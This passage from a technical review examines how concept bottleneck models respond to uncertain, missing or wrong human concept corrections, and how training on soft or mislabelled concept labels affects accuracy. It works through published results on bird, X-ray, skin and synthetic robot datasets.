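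One way round this is to enter only hard values and average the results. Suppose the model gives species A a probability of 0.80 if the chest is striped and 0.35 if it isn't. For a user who is 70 percent sure it is striped, the weighted average is 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.35 ≈ 0.67, close to the 0.69 from entering 0.7 directly. When many concepts are uncertain, there are too many combinations to compute, but one can draw a few at random. Shin and colleagues tested a version of this on the model's own concept estimates, with five random draws per image. The error was higher at first than with the raw probabilities, but the gap closed quickly as they corrected the concepts the model was least sure of. The same calculation would work for a person's probabilities.

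### When the user can't see the concept

Researchers have commonly entered 0 for concepts that an annotator could not judge, as in one of the two procedures that Koh and colleagues describe for hidden body parts. Because 0 also means "absent", the model can't distinguish a bird without a striped chest from a bird whose chest is behind a branch.

To isolate the effect of the encoding, Shin and colleagues selected CUB images for which the model had predicted every concept correctly, so intervening should have changed nothing. But when they used zeros for the concepts that were not visible, the error kept rising as they intervened on more concepts, until it was more than seven times as high as without intervention. All of the increase came from the encoding. The starting error was presumably small, since the model had made no mistakes about the concepts, so the ratio may make the increase look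 larger than it was.

Zeros do so much harm because f was trained on class-level labels, which mark every black tern as having black wings, even in pictures that don't show the wings. Entering 0 for wings that aren't visible replaces the value f was trained on with evidence against the correct class.

In their supplement, Collins and colleagues report a similar effect on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays in which some findings are labeled "uncertain". Entering 0 for these findings made interventions less effective than entering a value above 0, although only 5 percent of the labels were uncertain. The task was to predict whether an X-ray has no abnormal findings. This may exaggerate the effect, because even an uncertain finding is evidence that something is abnormal. It is also unclear how many of the "uncertain" labels reflect a doctor's doubt, since some may come from the process that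 extracted the labels.

Another common idea is to enter 0.5 for "I don't know". In the running example, this raises the probability of species A from 0.45 to 0.60 and corrects the answer, but only by luck. The user gave no information about the chest, and the probability rose because 0.5 replaced a model estimate of 0.2 that was too low. If the model had correctly estimated 0.95, entering 0.5 would have lowered the probability of A from 0.79 to 0.60.

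| What the user says about the striped chest | Value used | Probability of species A |
|---|---|---|
| "Definitely striped" | 1 | 0.80 |
| "Probably striped", read as 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.69 |
| "I don't know", entered as an even chance | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| "I can't see it", model's estimate kept | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| "I can't see it", entered as absent | 0 | 0.35 |

Most concept labels in CUB are 0, so 0.5 isn't a neutral value. It is much higher than the probability that a typical concept is present. Entering 0.5 for each of the 15 belly colours would imply seven or eight colours on one belly.

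Keeping the model's estimate is safer when the user has no information to add, although it leaves the mistake in the example uncorrected. When the user is only fairly sure, their answer still adds information, and the model's estimate may too. Combining the two probabilities requires a measure of how reliable each one is, which the section on trusting answers covers.

People also say "I don't know" for different reasons. A user may not know what a rufous belly looks like, in which case an expert could answer. Or the information may be missing from the input, as when a restaurant review praises the food but doesn't mention the noise, and then no expert can help. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 52.2 percent of the concept annotations are "unknown" in CEBaB, a dataset of restaurant reviews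 with concepts such as food and noise. A standard CBM represents both kinds of "I don't know" with the same value, either 0 or 0.5.

### What happened when researchers entered uncertain answers

Collins and colleagues used four kinds of data to test the effect of uncertain answers, first with simulated uncertainty and then with real people. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are from 2023 and apply to models trained on hard labels.

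The first test used UMNIST, a set of artificial images that the researchers built from handwritten digits. Each example contains ten digits, each a zero or a one, and the model has to count the ones. Each digit is a concept. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the amount of doubt. The answer for a one is a random value between 1 − δ and 1, and the answer for a zero is a random value between 0 and δ. At δ = 0.6, for example, the answers for ones range from 0.4 to 1, so about one in six falls below 0.5 and wrongly indicates that the digit is more likely a zero.

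Even a low level of doubt made interventions considerably less effective for both CBMs and CEMs. The effect grew with δ and was particularly sharp for CEMs at δ = 0.6. When Collins and colleagues removed half of the concepts from the training data, interventions lowered the accuracy of CBMs, and doubt made this worse. CEMs, which are designed for incomplete concept lists, did better.

The UMNIST experiment can't isolate the effect of doubtful answers, because the researchers blended each digit with one of the other kind to make the images match the answers. A higher δ therefore also made the images harder for the model to read. On the chest X-rays, they added the same artificial doubt to the 13 concepts the model used to predict whether an X-ray was clean, and performance again fell as doubt increased.

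Both simulations spread doubt evenly over all concepts. In the third test, Collins and colleagues used the confidence words of the original CUB workers, which vary from question to question. The results of this test depended heavily on the number chosen for "probably", and also on whose answers the researchers entered. They tried both instance-level answers and population-level ones, which average the soft labels of all workers who had described birds of the same species.

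Accuracy was markedly higher with the population-level answers than with the instance-level answers an actual user gives. Some improvement was likely because averaging removes individual mistakes. But like the majority-voted labels, the averages describe the species instead of the bird in the photograph, so they also help to reveal the species the model is meant to predict. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects, so the higher accuracy is weak evidence of what a more careful individual could achieve.

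In the fourth test, Collins and colleagues entered the CUB-S answers, with their detailed probabilities, and tried two ways of choosing which concept to enter next. One picked at random. The other, which they call Skyline, tried every remaining concept and took the one whose answer most increased the probability of the right species. Skyline can't be used in practice, because it requires knowing both the species and the person's answers in advance, but it indicates how much the answers could help.

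CEMs handled these answers poorly. With Skyline, accuracy rose quickly at first, so some answers clearly helped, but it fell towards the end, when only the less useful answers remained. Some answers corrected a wrong prediction, and others made a correct one wrong. Answers about the colour of the upperparts were often among the last Skyline chose. Training on soft labels reduced the drops in accuracy but did not eliminate them, and CBMs did worse than CEMs.

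These results don't show how accurate the models would be with real users. The photographs over-represented birds that the models get wrong, and the participants were paid volunteers who may have known little about birds. They also never saw the model's estimates. A user who sees a good estimate can leave it alone, but the experiment replaced it with the participant's answer. Still, it seems well supported that real answers can lower the accuracy of a model that improves steadily with corrections from the simulated oracle, even when people can say how sure they are.

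### Giving doubt its own input

A single number per concept has to express both what the user believes and how much they know. A value of 0.5 can mean that the user has studied the chest and finds the markings borderline, or that the chest is out of the frame. Several later designs represent doubt separately, but they mostly represent the model's doubt and still simulate the user.

An early example is the probabilistic concept bottleneck model from 2023, which represents each concept by a spread of possible values. *Tell Me How Sure You Are* (2026) summarises the model's results on CUB, where the uncertainty increases when the relevant part of the picture is obscured and helps in choosing which concepts to correct.

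Mukherjee and colleagues use two separate signals of uncertainty. Their model contains five concept predictors, and disagreement between them indicates that the model has more to learn. Another output, trained on disagreement between annotators, estimates how ambiguous the text itself is. Their example is the sentence "The waiter was efficient, I suppose." A model's prediction may be uncertain because the training data contained few such phrases, or because competent readers would disagree about whether the sentence is praise. More training data would help only in the first case.

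On CEBaB, one version of the model gave ambiguity estimates that correlated at 0.74 with how often annotators answered "unknown", compared with 0.30 for a standard CBM's uncertainty. The new model had an advantage in this comparison because it had learned from the annotators' disagreement and the standard CBM had not. On a dataset of emotions in online comments, the correlation was only 0.18. Models can apparently learn where people will be unsure, but not equally well for every task.

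The five predictors also give each concept a range of probabilities, from the lowest estimate to the highest. Mukherjee and colleagues carry such ranges through a linear label predictor by computing the lowest and highest possible scores. A person could also answer with a range. If a user puts the probability of a striped chest between 0.5 and 0.8, the score in the running example lies between 0.4 and 1.0, and the probability of species A between 0.60 and 0.73. A user who can't see the chest could give the full range from 0 to 1, which puts the probability of species A between 0.35 and 0.80. This wide range would show that the prediction depends on the chest, which a single answer of 0 or 0.5 would not show.

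*ReCBM* (2026) describes a model that accepts a separate uncertainty value u for each concept, which a later stage uses to refine the concept estimates. To test this input, the experiment first reversed some of the model's concept predictions, so that some wrong predictions were marked as certain and some right ones as uncertain. It then corrected the markings without changing the concept values, setting u to 1 for the wrong predictions and to 0 for the right ones. Both concept and label predictions improved on all three datasets, including CUB, and the improvement grew with the share of markings corrected.

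This suggests that people could help by identifying an unreliable estimate, even if they can't supply a better one. If a branch hides the bird's chest, a user could mark the 0.2 for striped chest as doubtful, and the model could then use the throat and other visible parts. So far, though, the evidence comes from another simulated oracle, and it relies on the demanding assumption that the oracle knows which of the model's predictions are wrong.

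## What wrong corrections do

Users can say when they can't see a bird's chest, but if they misread it, they enter a wrong value with full confidence, and the model uses that value like any other. Whether corrections help overall depends on how often the person is right compared with the model and on which concepts the person gets wrong.

### Is the person more accurate than the model?

Suppose a model gets a concept right with probability m and a person gets it right with probability h. The person picks n concepts at random and overwrites the model's values. On average, n × m of those values were right before and n × h are right afterwards, so the number of correct values changes by

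n × h − n × m = n(h − m),

or h − m per concept. If the person is right 80 percent of the time and the model 70 percent, ten corrections add one correct value on average. If the model is right 95 percent of the time, the same ten corrections remove one and a half.

On CUB, the CBMs of Koh and colleagues matched about 97 percent of the class-level labels, while the crowdworkers' answers match about 82 percent. If one worker's answers replaced all 112 predictions, the number of mismatches would rise from about 3 to about 20. Some of those mismatches would be truthful answers about an atypical bird, but such answers can also mislead f, as with the young bird that has no stripes yet.

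Changing only the values that look wrong doesn't help much. With yes-or-no concepts, every concept the user checks still ends up with the user's own answer, as if they had overwritten them all. The only difference is that an estimate they accept stays at, say, 0.9 instead of becoming 1.

Choosing which concepts to check helps. A model that is right 95 percent of the time overall might be right only 60 percent of the time on concepts where its estimates are close to 0.5. Replacing those estimates with answers from a person who is right 80 percent of the time would give 20 more correct values per 100 concepts checked, on average.

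### Which mistakes matter

Two users with the same accuracy can have opposite effects on the label. In the running example, the score is 2 × (striped chest) + 1 × (white throat) − 1.5, and the bird belongs to species A and has both features. Two users each get one of the two concepts right. The first is right only about the chest, so the score is 2 + 0 − 1.5 = 0.5, the probability of species A is 0.62, and the model correctly answers A. The second is right only about the throat, so the score is 0 + 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, the probability falls to 0.38, and the model wrongly answers B.

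The model's own estimate matters as well. It gave the white throat 0.9, so a correct answer adds only 0.1 to the score, while a wrong one takes away 0.9. It gave the striped chest 0.2, so a correct answer adds 1.6 and a wrong one takes away 0.4. For a linear f there is a simple rule. If a concept has weight w and the model gives the true answer a probability q, a person who is right with probability h moves the score towards its true value by

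w × (h − q)

on average. For a person who is right 80 percent of the time, this is 2 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.2 for the chest and 1 × (0.8 − 0.9) = −0.1 for the throat. That person should correct the chest and leave the throat alone.

Predicting the effect of a correction therefore requires knowing how accurate the person and the model each are on every concept, and how much weight that concept carries. Even with perfect corrections, Koh and colleagues found that knee X-ray models with a linear label predictor benefited less than those with a non-linear one, although the two kinds had been about equally accurate on both concepts and labels. They suggested that the average concept accuracy might hide differences between individual concepts.

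### Responding to help and resisting mistakes

The first tests of wrong corrections used a simple worst case, in which every corrected value was wrong. In their 2022 paper on CEMs, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues picked concepts at random, a whole group at a time on CUB, and set them to the wrong values. Ordinary CBMs quickly became less accurate, while CEMs lost little accuracy after a few errors but more as the errors accumulated.

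According to the researchers, a wrong correction still leaves a CEM with useful information. If a user wrongly says the chest isn't striped, f receives the vector c⁻ instead of c⁺, but c⁻ also contains details of the picture that help identify the bird.

The same experiment included a hybrid CBM, which adds unlabelled channels to the usual concept probabilities. Corrections hardly affected it, whether right or wrong, because its f had learned to rely on the extra channels, which no user can correct. A model can thus be very robust to human error simply because corrections have little effect on it.

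A year later came a model designed to do the opposite. Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Receive Help*, argued that CBMs respond unreliably to corrections because nothing in their training rewards them for responding well. Their model, IntCEM, is a CEM that practises being corrected:

1. For each training image, the procedure sets a random quarter of the concepts, on average, to their true values.
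2. A part of the model called the policy then picks up to six further concepts, one at a time, and the procedure sets each of them to its true value too. The policy learns to imitate Skyline, the rule described earlier that always picks the most helpful concept.
3. The model is penalised for a wrong label both before and after these further corrections. Each correction raises the later penalty by 10 percent, so a mistake after six of them costs about 1.8 times as much as one at the start.

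With correct answers for a randomly chosen half of the concept groups in CUB, IntCEM reached 96.1 percent accuracy, compared with 89.7 percent for a CEM. When the policy chose the concepts instead, IntCEM reached 99.2 percent.

With deliberately wrong answers, IntCEM's accuracy fell drastically after a few corrections, and it fell further when the policy chose which concepts to correct. The researchers had expected the drop because every correction during training was true, so the model had learned to rely on corrections. The policy's additional effect also makes sense, because it looks for the concepts whose values matter most, and wrong values for those concepts do the most harm.

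The table shows the 2023 paper's accuracy results on CUB with correct answers given in random order, alongside what the two papers report about wrong answers.

| Model | No corrections | Half of the groups correct | All groups correct | After a few wrong corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, independent training | 60.3% | 92.2% | 99.0% | drops quickly |
| CEM | 79.0% | 89.7% | 96.8% | loses little |
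| IntCEM | about 78% | 96.1% | 99.9% | drops sharply |

The two models that gained the most from correct answers also lost the most from wrong ones. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (Huang, Lai and Yue, 2025) similarly reports that models that depend more on their concept values gain more from correct interventions and lose more from incorrect ones.

For a linear f, the trade-off follows from the arithmetic. Doubling a concept's weight doubles the effect of correct and wrong answers alike, because f receives only a number, with no indication of whether the answer is correct. More complicated models could compare the answer with the picture and discount a claim that the picture contradicts, which is roughly what the leftover detail in a CEM's vectors allows. The 2023 paper proposes such error-correcting mechanisms as future work, along with accounting for the user's uncertainty. Models could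 also consult people only where they are likely to be right. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) does this by training models to hand over concepts selectively to inaccurate experts.

These tests simulate a user who is wrong every time, which is unrealistic, so they show which models are fragile but not how much accuracy the models would lose with an ordinary user. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) is somewhat more realistic. It assigns wrong values to selected concepts to imitate an expert's mistakes, and finds that even slight errors cause a pronounced extra loss.

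### Robots, with an expert who is right 80 percent of the time

The robot benchmark of Skirzyński and colleagues provides the most informative simulation so far. Models sort drawings of fictional robots into two types, Glorps and Drents. Because the researchers wrote the sorting rule, they know which concepts matter and how much.

A robot scores 6 points for each of five features: a closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears. Pointy feet add 8 points, knees subtract 3 and elbows subtract 2. Robots with more than 16.5 points are nearly always Glorps and the others are nearly always Drents, with some randomness near the threshold. Every feature except elbows is a concept that a user can correct.

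The drawings are only 32 pixels wide, and at that size the concept predictor recognises knees no better than chance. Knees carry the smallest weight of the seven concepts, but they still decide the robot's type in about one in six of the possible combinations of parts. A model that guesses the knees will get roughly half of those robots wrong, or about 8 percent of all robots.

Skirzyński and colleagues tested four kinds of model:

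- a CBM
- a CEM
- a ProbCBM, the probabilistic model described earlier
- an ECBM, which learns concepts and labels together and predicts from the image until someone makes a correction, then from the concept values

For comparison, an ordinary network with no concepts was right about 88 percent of the time.

The corrections came from three sources: the usual perfect oracle, a simulated expert who is right 80 percent of the time on every concept, and a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which looked at a larger, 224-pixel image of each robot and answered questions about its parts.

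The experiment focused on uncertain cases. For each robot, it used the model's concept probabilities to estimate the chance that an answer would change the label, and it skipped the robot if that chance was 20 percent or less. For the rest, it corrected the most decisive concepts, up to a limit of one, three or all of them.

These are the accuracies, in percent, when the concept list contained the right concepts, averaged over ten training runs:

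| Model | No corrections | Perfect, up to one | Perfect, all | Expert, up to one | Expert, all | Language model, up to one | Language model, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 84.5 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 86.0 | 83.9 | 83.6 |
| CEM | 84.2 | 87.8 | 89.2 | 85.4 | 84.6 | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| ProbCBM | 86.8 | 87.2 | 90.2 | 85.4 | 84.3 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| ECBM | 87.3 | 85.0 | 91.0 | 84.4 | 85.4 | 84.0 | 84.7 |

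With perfect answers, the CBM's accuracy rose from 84.5 to 92.0 percent, and a single correction per robot produced nearly all of that gain. With the 80 percent expert, one correction raised accuracy to 88.6 percent, but correcting everything brought it down to 86.0.

More corrections made the results worse because h − m, the expert's accuracy minus the model's, is negative for some of the concepts corrected later. The first correction usually goes to the knees, where the expert is right 80 percent of the time and the model 50 percent, so each correction gains 0.30 correct values on average. Later corrections reach concepts that the model already predicts accurately. If it is right about the shape of the head 95 percent of the time, say, each correction there loses 0.15 correct values on average. The head also counts for twice as many points as the knees, so mistakes about it are more likely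 to change the label.

The trade-off between accepting help and resisting error also appears here, at a more realistic error rate. When every concept was corrected, perfect answers raised the CBM's accuracy by 7.5 points, but the expert's mistakes removed 6.0 of those points. The CEM was slightly less sensitive to mistakes, losing 4.6 points, but it had gained only 5.0 from perfect answers, so almost no benefit remained. The ProbCBM and the ECBM ended up less accurate than they were without corrections.

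With the 80 percent expert, the CBM with a single correction was the only model in the table that beat a network that needs no human corrections, and it did so by less than a point.

### A language model with the same average accuracy

On average, the language model was about as accurate as the simulated expert, answering about 80 percent of the concept questions correctly, but its corrections were far less useful. Skirzyński and colleagues calculate that the CBM recovered 42 percent of the possible gain with the expert's corrections and only 11 percent with the language model's.

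Those percentages combine results from two concept lists. One contains the right concepts, and the other replaces the general distinction between pointy and flat feet with six particular foot types. With the right concepts, up to one correction from the language model lowered the CBM's accuracy slightly, from 84.5 to 83.9 percent. With the foot types, the language model raised accuracy from 77.6 to 80.5 percent, and the expert raised it to 81.8 percent.

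The difference between the two sources is due to their accuracy on knees. The language model was right about knees for 50 percent of the robots, no better than the CBM. It must have been somewhat more accurate than the expert on the other concepts to reach the same average, but the CBM's predictions for those rarely needed correcting.

To test this explanation, the researchers exchanged the two sources' answers about knees and kept everything else the same, including which robots and concepts were corrected. With up to one correction, the CBM's accuracy changed as follows:

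| Source of the corrections | Accuracy with the right concepts |
|---|---|
| Expert | 88.6% |
| Language model | 83.9% |
| Language model, with the expert's answers about knees | 88.5% |
| Expert, with the language model's answers about knees | 84.0% |

The results swapped almost exactly. Exchanging the answers on any other single concept changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was a small model even in 2025, and a current one may well recognise the knees. Concentrated errors would still be a danger, probably with people too. The simulated expert makes mistakes evenly across all concepts, whereas the dermatologists in the previous section agreed much more about branching blood vessels than about pigment network. People and models may also struggle with the same features, because small or blurred ones are hard for both. In that case h is low exactly where m is low, and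 asking about the model's least certain concepts brings little benefit.

The benchmark assumes an expert who doesn't have this problem. Skirzyński and colleagues note that at low resolution, neither people nor the model can see knees. An expert who gets them right 80 percent of the time therefore needs a sharper image than the model has. That can happen in practice, for instance when a hospital trains a model on reduced images and its doctors view the originals. But a user who sees only what the model sees would do worse.

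Poor answers can be even less useful when one of the two types is rare. In a variant of the task, one robot in eight is a Drent, with an open mouth, flat feet and knees, and the rest are Glorps. When every uncertain case was fully corrected, the CBM's accuracy was 97.3 percent with perfect answers, 90.6 percent with the expert and 87.5 percent with the language model, the same as a model that always answers "Glorp".

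One way to avoid bad answers about knees is to make the model ignore them. Skirzyński and colleagues tried a version of the CBM with a rule that knees must not count against a robot being a Glorp. Knees do count against it, so the rule pushed their weight to zero. This model was more accurate before any corrections because it no longer relied on a guess about knees. But perfect corrections added only 1 to 2 points instead of about 8. Which version is better depends on whether the eventual user can see knees, which ordinary accuracy tests don't measure.

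### Telling human error from faults in the model

Overwriting a leaky estimate can itself lower accuracy, so a drop after a correction isn't always the person's fault. Skirzyński and colleagues measured this effect with the control mentioned earlier, in which they corrected each model with its own rounded answers. For example, if the model gave antennae a probability of 0.7, they entered 1. Any loss of accuracy therefore came from the overwriting.

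The next table compares this control with true values. It covers only the robots that received corrections, so the changes are larger than for the whole test set. The figures are percentage points, averaged over the three limits on the number of corrections. The models in the two right-hand columns learned their concepts from labels supplied by the AI model CLIP rather than from the true values.

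| Model | Right concepts, own answers | Right concepts, true values | CLIP-labelled, own answers | CLIP-labelled, true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.0 | +25.4 | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| CEM | −16.4 | +18.0 | −3.6 | −1.0 |
| ProbCBM | −15.3 | +3.2 | −13.8 | −9.7 |
| ECBM | −11.2 | −1.6 | −44.5 | −43.2 |

The CBM with the right concepts lost no points when it received its own answers, because its f had learned from true 0s and 1s. The other three models lost between 11 and 16 points even when the answers contained no mistakes.

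Corrections can lower accuracy for different reasons in different models. When a user corrects a ProbCBM, the model replaces a representation of the image with a fixed vector for "present" or "absent". For a concept it can't recognise, such as knees, the two vectors are almost identical, so the correction removes information and adds almost none. The ECBM stops predicting from the image as soon as someone corrects it, so the first corrections can lower accuracy even when they are right.

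The control matters for interface design. If a user clicks "yes" to confirm a CEM's correct concept prediction, the program could either keep the model's estimate or replace it with 1. Replacing it can change the predicted label even though the user and the model agree.

The effect of a person's corrections can now be split into three parts:

total effect = (own answers − no corrections) + (true values − own answers) + (person's answers − true values).

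The first part is the loss from overwriting, the second is the gain from knowing the truth, and the third is the loss from human error. For the CBM with the right concepts and the 80 percent expert correcting everything, the three parts are 0, +7.5 and −6.0 points, which leaves a gain of 1.5, and all of the loss comes from human error. For the models with CLIP-labelled concepts, most of the loss occurs even when the models' own answers are used for overwriting, so a more careful user could do little to reduce it.

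Automating both the concepts and the corrections gave the worst result. One CBM with concepts written by a language model was right 72.7 percent of the time without corrections and 64.1 percent after full correction with true values. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made the corrections instead, accuracy fell to 41.1 percent, worse than random guessing. The accuracy of CEMs with automated concepts hardly changed, mainly because only about 5 percent of robots had predictions uncertain enough to correct.

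Skirzyński and colleagues found similar losses on real images. On Derm7pt, a collection of skin photographs that clinicians annotated with seven concepts, correcting every concept raised a CBM's accuracy from 69.0 to 83.8 percent. A CBM whose concept labels came from CLIP started at 69.7 percent and fell to 60.0 percent after up to two corrections.

On 25 species from CUB, the researchers used the crowdworkers' original answers for all 312 attributes. Correcting every attribute raised the accuracy of a CBM trained on those answers from 39.6 to 70.6 percent, but up to ten corrections raised it only to 42.5 percent. Correcting every attribute with the same answers lowered the CLIP-labelled model's accuracy from 84.8 to 44.5 percent. Careless annotators alone can't explain such a large loss, since their answers helped the model trained on them. The CUB figures come from a single training run.

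Correcting only some of the concepts can make a model less accurate, even if every correction is right. In the simulated test by Galliamov and colleagues, the accuracy of jointly trained CBMs that pass on probabilities dipped midway through the sequence of corrections. The researchers blame leakage, and their own models, which are trained to limit it, improved steadily. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that replacing a wrong concept with its true value can increase a model's expected error by any amount, even when its leakage almost exactly meets two conditions that earlier work proposed for leakage to be harmless. In the paper's tests on CUB, which used only correct values, 91.2 percent of the correction sequences passed through a point where the model did worse than with no corrections, even though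 it had been trained to do well once every concept was corrected.

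## Training on uncertain and mislabelled concepts

Most of the models described so far learned from hard labels that the training procedure treated as correct. They received uncertain or wrong values only when someone entered them. Researchers have tried to prepare models for such values by training on soft labels or by limiting the damage from wrong labels.

### What a soft label rewards

CBMs usually learn their concepts by minimising the cross-entropy loss. If p is the predicted probability that a concept is present and t is its label, then

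loss = −t × ln(p) − (1 − t) × ln(1 − p).

The table compares a hard label of 1 with a soft label of 0.7:

| Predicted probability | Loss with hard label 1 | Loss with soft label 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.93 |

More confidence always lowers the loss with the hard label, but with the soft label the loss is lowest at a prediction of 0.7, and a prediction of 0.95 gives a higher loss than a prediction of 0.5. The slope of the loss with respect to the concept's logit is p − t, where p is the prediction and t is the label, so it is zero only when the two are equal.

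The choice of labels also affects the label predictor f, which receives mostly values near 0 and 1 when the labels are hard. Soft labels give it more intermediate values, so it can learn how to handle a 0.7 before a user enters one.

### Training for unsure users

Collins and colleagues tested training on uncertain concepts by replacing the hard concept labels with probabilities and leaving the final labels unchanged. On UMNIST, their digit-counting task, they trained CEMs at several levels of doubt (δ) and then entered answers for half of the digits, also at several levels of doubt. When the answers were fairly doubtful (δ of 0.4 or 0.6), CEMs trained with a δ of 0.2 or 0.4 did better than one trained on hard labels. The level of doubt in training didn't have to match the level in the answers, which is useful because designers rarely know how unsure their users will be.

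Too much softness in training hurt, however. At δ = 1, the labels for ones and zeros both range evenly from 0 to 1, so they contain no information about the digit. The benefit therefore peaks at a moderate level of softness, which Collins and colleagues call a "sweet spot".

Soft training also did better on the chest X-rays when doubt was simulated. But changing the training value for the dataset's own "uncertain" labels made little difference, partly because few labels are marked that way.

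On CUB, training on soft labels built from the original workers' confidence words helped even with the hardest simulated users, who answered about individual photographs and spread their doubt over every option. Training on averages over all workers who had described a species also helped with these individual answers, again at a moderate level of softness.

The gains carried over only partly to the real participants' probabilities in CUB-S, where soft training reduced the drops in accuracy without eliminating them. This is unsurprising, because the training labels converted each confidence word into probabilities over the options by a fixed rule, while participants distributed their doubt in their own ways. Soft labels can teach f how to use a probability such as 0.7, but they offer little protection when a participant is confidently wrong and gives a 1 where the correct value is 0.

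### When the labels are wrong

Unlike a soft label, a wrong label gives a false value with full certainty. On average, though, random errors act much like soft labels. If one label in five is flipped, a concept that is present has an average label of 0.8, and a prediction of 0.8 minimises the expected cross-entropy. But a large network can memorise the wrong labels of individual pictures instead of averaging over them, especially when it has few training pictures.

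*An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* measured the harm from mislabelled training data on CUB and on AwA2, which has 37,322 photographs of 50 animal species with 85 concepts. The researchers flipped each concept label in the training data with a probability of 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent. They also flipped species labels, but noise in the concepts alone did almost as much harm as noise in both.

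The table shows accuracy on CUB, in percent, for independently trained CBMs with a linear f. The third column shows the paper's remedy, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). The last column shows the ordinary model after the simulated oracle corrected every concept.

| Labels flipped | No corrections | No corrections, trained with SAM | Every concept corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3 | 79.0 | 99.8 |
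| 10% | 57.7 | 61.8 | 98.4 |
| 20% | 50.3 | 54.2 | 95.7 |
| 30% | 23.3 | 28.5 | 89.4 |
| 40% | 4.0 | 5.0 | 53.1 |

Correcting every concept removes the concept predictor g from the calculation, so the decline in the last column reflects damage to f, which learned from the flipped labels. At 40 percent noise, a user who answered all 112 questions perfectly would get worse results than the clean model gives without corrections. For Le Conte's sparrow, "grey back" was among the most influential concepts after clean training but had almost no weight after training with 40 percent noise.

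Accuracy was more resilient to noise on AwA2 than on CUB. Without corrections, it fell from 86.5 percent to 77.1 percent at 30 percent noise, then to 41.9 percent at 40 percent. AwA2 has far more photographs per species than CUB, which probably makes random errors more likely to cancel out.

The damage to g was also uneven. For a given species, about 23 percent of the concepts lost more accuracy than average. At 40 percent noise, accuracy was 39.6 percent on these concepts and 98.6 percent on the rest. The paper suggests that the vulnerable concepts are more ambiguous. A simpler explanation is that they are mostly the concepts the species has. Most of CUB's labels mark a concept as absent, so a model that has learned little will tend to predict "absent", which is right for most concepts but wrong for the ones that identify the bird.

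Errors that are the same for every photograph of a species do much less harm to accuracy than random errors. When ChatGPT labelled the concepts species by species, its labels matched the standard ones only 21.8 percent of the time by the paper's measure. A CBM trained on them still reached 68.5 percent accuracy, compared with 57.7 percent when one label in ten was flipped at random. The model can still use consistently wrong labels to identify the species, but they are much less useful to a person, who would correct the concepts according to what the words mean.

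### What sharpness-aware minimisation recovers

Ordinary training looks for weights w with a low loss. SAM looks for weights whose loss stays low even after the worst small change ε to them:

minimise over w the largest value of loss(w + ε), for all ε no longer than ρ.

Each SAM training step moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, measures the slope there, and uses that slope to update the original weights. Memorising individual wrong labels tends to require finely tuned weights, which SAM discourages.

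On CUB, noise lowered accuracy by 24 points at 20 percent noise and by 70 points at 40 percent. SAM raised accuracy by about 4 points at 20 percent noise and 1 point at 40 percent. It also added 4.7 points with clean labels, so much of its benefit is unrelated to label errors. On AwA2, SAM raised accuracy from 82.3 to 85.7 percent at 20 percent noise and from 41.9 to 46.5 percent at 40 percent. In CEMs trained on CUB, it raised the share of concepts predicted correctly by at most 0.8 points at any noise level.

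The training method made a much bigger difference. With 40 percent of CUB's labels flipped, a jointly trained CBM still predicted the right species 50.1 percent of the time, compared with 4.0 percent for an independently trained one. But it got only 57.3 percent of the concepts right, compared with 85.4 percent for the independent model. Always answering "absent" would score about 80 percent. The joint model's concept outputs, which a user is supposed to check, must therefore have carried other information about the species. This is leakage again.

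### Treating a label as a preference

Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, changed the loss itself. They adapted a method for training language models on pairs of answers, where a person has marked one answer as better. Their loss, concept preference optimisation (CPO), assumes only that the dataset's label is better than a guess by the model. For each concept, training works like this:

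1. The model predicts a probability, say 0.6 for "striped chest".
2. The procedure draws a yes-or-no guess with that probability.
3. If the guess matches the label, the model doesn't change. If it differs, the model changes as it would under cross-entropy.

Let q be the probability the model gives to the label's value and q′ the probability it gives to the guess. In its simplest form, the loss is

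loss = −ln(q / (q + q′)).

When the guess and the label agree, q′ = q and the loss is a constant, ln 2. When they differ, q′ = 1 − q and the loss is −ln(q), which is cross-entropy. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logit has magnitude 1 − q. Under CPO, this gradient applies only when the guess differs from the label, which happens with probability 1 − q, so the average gradient has magnitude (1 − q)².

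Suppose the chest is striped but the label wrongly says it isn't. The model gives "not striped" a probability q of 0.4, so cross-entropy pushes towards the error with strength 0.6 and CPO with strength 0.36. If the model has begun to memorise the error and q has risen to 0.9, the strengths fall to 0.1 and 0.01. CPO therefore puts much less pressure on the model to become certain of a wrong label.

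Penaloza and colleagues also prove that label errors move CPO's updates less far from their error-free values than they move cross-entropy's. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the proof relies on CPO's updates never being larger than cross-entropy's, which is equally true when the labels are correct. Halving every cross-entropy update would also reduce the effect of label errors in this sense.

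The squared term in CPO makes models more cautious than their labels. If 80 percent of the labels for similar pictures mark a concept as present, cross-entropy settles at a probability of 0.8, while CPO settles where 0.8 × (1 − p)² = 0.2 × p², which gives about 0.67. In one example from the paper, a bird's white underparts were visible, and a CBM trained with cross-entropy gave them a probability of 1.00, while one trained with CPO gave 0.71. When the researchers covered the bird, the first model's probability dropped to 0.01, a confident prediction that the underparts weren't white, and the second's dropped to 0.53. Across many covered images, however, the two losses differed only modestly in how much uncertainty increased.

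### Noise tied to the annotators' confidence

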